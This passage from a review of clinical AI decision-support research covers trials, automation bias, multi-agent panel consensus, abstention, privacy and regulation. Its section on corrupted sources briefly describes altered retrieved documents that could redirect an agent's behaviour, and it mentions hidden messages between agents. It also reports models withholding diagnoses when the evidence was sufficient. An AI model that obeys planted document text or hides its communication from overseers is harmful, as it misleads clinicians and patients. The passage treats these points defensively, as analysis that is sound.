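| Quality of diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Patient outcome | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant, although reviewers judged the diagnoses better in both studies. In the first, the published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% to 29% of visits.

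Some of that improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. The reviewers saw only what the clinician had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to record more. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record it would appear to have made an error. OpenAI funded the first study and took part in the analysis.

Most of Penda's patients have infections, and many would recover whatever the exact diagnosis. Treatment fails for only about 2% of patients, so even a worthwhile improvement is hard to detect. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more because each clinician treats many patients. Agweyu and colleagues had about 4,700 in each group.

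The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

Clinicians also often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. During the first study, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how often they left red warnings unresolved, and the tool's effect grew after this began. Agweyu and colleagues' trial added no such incentives.

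The second trial may also have underestimated the effect because it began in the same network four days after the first study ended. In the first study, clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from it. If some of them then joined the group without the tool, they would have kept what they had learned.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these trials compared a retrieval or multi-agent system with its own base model. AMIE makes substantial additions to Gemini, but no patients in Boston talked to Gemini alone. In Nairobi, the clinicians without AI Consult had no AI, and AI Consult is GPT-4o with a detailed prompt that includes a summary of clinical guidelines. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial used a single prompted model. Any benefit in these studies is therefore evidence for using a language model, but does not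 show that adding retrieval or more agents helps.

Patient outcomes would be a poor way to compare a multi-agent panel with its base model, because outcomes will usually differ less between two AI systems than between either system and no AI. If more than 9,000 patients were too few to show a benefit from AI Consult, a trial making that comparison might need hundreds of thousands.

Comparing the quality of the advice would be much cheaper. For clinicians who didn't have AI Consult, Korom and colleagues ran it in a "shadow mode" that checked their notes and recorded warnings without displaying them. A hospital could run both a plain model and a panel this way on every visit, then ask physicians to judge the advice without knowing which system had produced it. Both systems would be tested on the same new patients and the same untidy notes, and neither could affect anyone's care.

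## Safety concerns raised by the gains and the failures

A system can raise physicians' average accuracy while leading some of them to abandon a correct diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

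Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Ahn describes a cancer-care agent tested on 20 fictional patients. Of the 245 parts of its answers, 91% were clinically correct and six were potentially harmful. Another agent could have the same accuracy with 20 potentially harmful parts.

### Persuasive advice that is wrong

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, depended heavily on the citations in Chanda and colleagues' study. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

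Trusting the citations was reasonable on average, which makes the problem hard to fix. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a source can support a wrong answer if it doesn't rule out other diagnoses. For the tired man with dark skin, an accurate article on iron overload would seem to support haemochromatosis.

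The study can't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources generously.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment.

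Half of the advice in the first group was sound, so the loss on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice the overall loss. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model. The trial shows that training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it doesn't measure everyday harm, because a system that is wrong half of the time is much worse than the ones in most of the studies above.

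Earlier studies of other kinds of AI had also found that clinicians became less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a 2023 study cited by Bokov and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians systematically biased predictions about patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. Adding visual explanations of the predictions reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and that improvement could be due to chance.

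Some apparent over-reliance is shared error, because a hard case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Their copilot combines an agent that searches clinical guidelines with one that proposes diagnoses, so it is closer than a plain chatbot to the systems compared here. Thirteen family physicians handled 260 difficult simulated consultations. The physicians listed the right disease among their top three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it.

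When the copilot's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% figure, but it was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the copilot's manufacturer, so an independent replication would be useful.

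Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue with an AI's help. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not change how often they followed wrong advice in this way, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although the test could easily miss a few serious cases.

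The format of the advice may matter more than whether it includes an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis this often:

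| GPT-4's output | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diseases, each with a short justification | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate, 12.2 points above those without AI. The high figure for lists is worrying because the systems in the earlier sections usually output a ranked list. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and on only four to seven of the 20, so a few unusually misleading cases could explain much of the gap. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

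### Agreement that hides mistakes

A panel's report can be persuasive because every agent supports it. But agreement after a discussion is much weaker evidence that the agents are right than independent agreement would be, because they were all given the same arguments.

Nguyen Van and colleagues measured the loss in their three-specialist panels by comparing the votes before and after the specialists read a shared report. The AUROC here is the chance that a wrong answer had less agreement behind it than a right one, counting ties as half, so 50% means that agreement is useless as a warning. These are the results on MedQA:

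| Base model | Unanimous, before and after | Unanimous and wrong, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2%, 96.8% | 8.2%, 15.0% | 69.2%, 54.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3%, 96.1% | 5.4%, 7.7% | 67.8%, 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8%, 83.7% | 11.2%, 24.3% | 66.9%, 57.2% |

When the specialists agreed from the start and still agreed at the end, the final answer was right 81–94% of the time, compared with only 58–63% when they began with a two-to-one split and then became unanimous. A doctor who saw two votes for haemochromatosis and one for Addison's disease might order another test, but after the consultation the doctor would probably see three votes for haemochromatosis.

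Converging on one answer isn't harmful in itself. Nguyen Van and colleagues simulated panels in which only dissenters with wrong answers changed their votes. These panels became as unanimous as the real ones, but the AUROC stayed at 66–68%. The AUROC fell to 55–57% when right and wrong dissenters switched equally often, which is close to what the real agents did.

Using different models helps only until they consult one another. On the Vietnamese exam questions, a panel of three different models was unanimous 39.6% of the time before consultation, and 86.3% of its unanimous answers were correct. After consultation, it was unanimous 78.9% of the time, but only 73.5% of those answers were correct, hardly better than for three copies of Qwen. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model adopting the others' answers.

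The simplest remedy is to record the votes before any discussion and show them to the doctor. This requires no extra computation, since the system has already produced them. A panel can also stop at that point if the specialists agree. Stopping early came within 0.4 points of the full procedure's accuracy in every test and averaged 4.5 to 7 model calls per question instead of nine.

Another remedy is to add an agent whose job is to disagree. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for "silent agreement", in which agents reach an answer without any real discussion or criticism. On hard exam questions, they found it in 64–89% of MedAgents' answers and 61% of MDAgents' answers. They blame it for most of the two systems' mistakes, but it occurred in most of the systems' answers overall. On MedQA, it occurred in 64% of all MedAgents' answers and 62% of its wrong ones,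 so answers reached this way were no less accurate than the rest. MDAgents showed more of a link between silent agreement and mistakes, with silent agreement in 61% of all its answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

One multi-agent system includes a "Catfish" agent that challenges the panel when it seems to be agreeing too easily, and does so more forcefully when the agreement is quick and uncritical. With GPT-4o, adding this agent reduced the share of medium-difficulty questions with silent agreement from 62% to 17%, and raised accuracy on the hard MedQA questions from 36% to 50%. A version with a neutral tone scored 45%. But AFlow, which has no such dissenter, scored 48% with the same model, and the Catfish version makes extra model calls.

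Almasoud's critic, which had to attack every diagnosis, had the opposite effect and sharply reduced accuracy on MAC's cases. One likely reason for the difference is that the Catfish agent can decide not to intervene, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and cases. It is also unclear whether agreement becomes a better warning sign when a panel includes a dissenter.

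People in a group sometimes check less carefully because each leaves the job to the others, and a panel of agents might have the same problem. Ahn lists divided responsibility and hidden messages between agents among the risks of multi-agent systems and recommends keeping a log that identifies the patient, each agent's role and the source of each input.

### Knowing when not to answer

Passing doubtful cases to a doctor could make a system safer. The system's coverage is the share of cases it answers itself, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lower coverage reduces selective risk only if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

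Nguyen Van and colleagues' panel of Qwen3-32B agents got 16.7% of the MedQA questions wrong. Suppose it answers 800 out of every 1,000 questions and passes the other 200 to a doctor:

| How the system chooses the 200 | Wrong answers among the other 800 |
|---|---|
| At random | 134 |
| Least agreement after consultation | 124 |
| Least agreement before consultation | 82 |

For the same amount of extra work by the doctor, using the earlier votes prevents about five times as many errors as using the later ones, when both are compared with choosing at random. Agreement among five self-consistency samples was an even better guide, with an AUROC of 78% for the same model. None of these methods can catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

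How much risk to accept depends on the harm. Let *p* be the probability that the diagnosis is right, *L* the cost of a wrong diagnosis and *c* the cost of passing the case to a doctor. The system should answer only if:

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as harmful as a referral, the system should answer only when *p*, the probability that its diagnosis is right, is above 90%. This rule requires a well-calibrated system, so that diagnoses given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. A good AUROC is not enough, because it shows only that the system tends to rank correct diagnoses above wrong ones. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess uncertainty less consistently than accuracy.

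Simply offering a model the option to abstain may not help. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B was right on 47.8% of questions when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 22.2% of them and its accuracy fell to 37.2%. If the 37.2% counts abstentions as wrong, the model was right on about 48% of the questions it chose to answer, which is about what abstaining at random would produce. When the prompt also included worked examples, it abstained on only 1.3%.

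Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested when models give a diagnosis, ask for one more finding, or hand the case to a clinician. They took 50 artificial patients from DDXPlus and revealed a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of each patient's findings, making 200 cases. Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. With all the findings revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of the patients, while Qwen asked for more information on half of them, even though there was none left to give.

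Letting Qwen ask a question, as well as diagnose or abstain, did not make it safer overall. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 137 diagnoses and got 105 right, or 77%. When it could also ask a question, it gave 108 diagnoses and got 78 right, or 72%. It avoided 14 of its 32 earlier mistakes but no longer gave the right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 situations it had diagnosed correctly before. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after choosing its own question and 57% of the time after receiving a random finding, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnoses it gave after choosing its own question were no more accurate.

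Models also err in opposite directions. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark that reveals each case in stages, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and MedGemma 27B often gave a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake less often but frequently withheld a diagnosis when the evidence was sufficient. A hospital would therefore need to reset and retest the threshold for giving a diagnosis for each model.

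### Corrupted sources and private records

A search can return text that is false, out of date or deliberately altered. Such an error is harder to catch than a random model error, because it can affect every patient whose case leads to the same document. A panel or a majority vote gives little protection if all the agents read that document, because they will agree and their report will cite it as support.

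The main defences are to limit who can add to the collection, give each document a date and version, remove guidelines that have been replaced, and record which passages contributed to each answer. The system should treat retrieved text as evidence and never as instructions, or a document could change how the agent behaves. Kim and colleagues' evidence filter improved accuracy by removing irrelevant passages, but it does not check whether a passage is true, so it would probably accept an outdated guideline or a false passage written to look relevant.

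Retrieving patient records creates a privacy risk even when every record is accurate. The later version of the MedRAG copilot puts the records of three earlier patients into the prompt for a new patient. A hospital using it may therefore send four people's details to the company that runs the model. Removing names may not be enough, because an unusual combination of age, disease and history can identify someone. A multi-agent panel increases the exposure if each agent receives the records and the system stores the agents' conversation.

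A hospital can help protect patients' privacy by running the model on its own computers, but this limits its choice of model. For this reason, Kim and colleagues could test Llama but not GPT-4o on the Yale dermatology records. A hospital can also send less of each record to an outside model. Cahoon and colleagues were studying retrieval rather than privacy, but their results suggest that a hospital could search a patient's notes by meaning and share much less of the record without losing useful information. Access rules still have to apply to the search itself, so that doctors can't use the system to read records that are otherwise off limits to them.

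### What regulators require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It advises health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

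A literature-search tool for doctors could qualify, but a system that reads scans or advises patients directly could not. The fourth condition is based on the assumption that doctors are less likely to over-rely on a recommendation when they can see the basis for it. Chanda and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since physicians most often gave up right answers when they had looked at the sources and found them convincing.

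The maker of software that does count as a device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A later change generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new base model, a different document collection or an extra agent could therefore each require a new application. Since 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The FDA does not review changes to exempt software.

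The European Union's medical device regulation covers more of this software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must tell that body about any substantial changes it plans. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. It requires logs and human oversight, and the people overseeing the system must be able to watch for automation bias. A substantial change that the original assessment did not cover requires a new assessment. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to delay them.

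Under either set of rules, a hospital still needs to test a changed system on its own cases, even when the new component looks better. GPT-4.1 beat Llama-4 on Shao and colleagues' hard questions, but a clinic that switched to it on that evidence could have ended up with a system that hardly ever gave a diagnosis.
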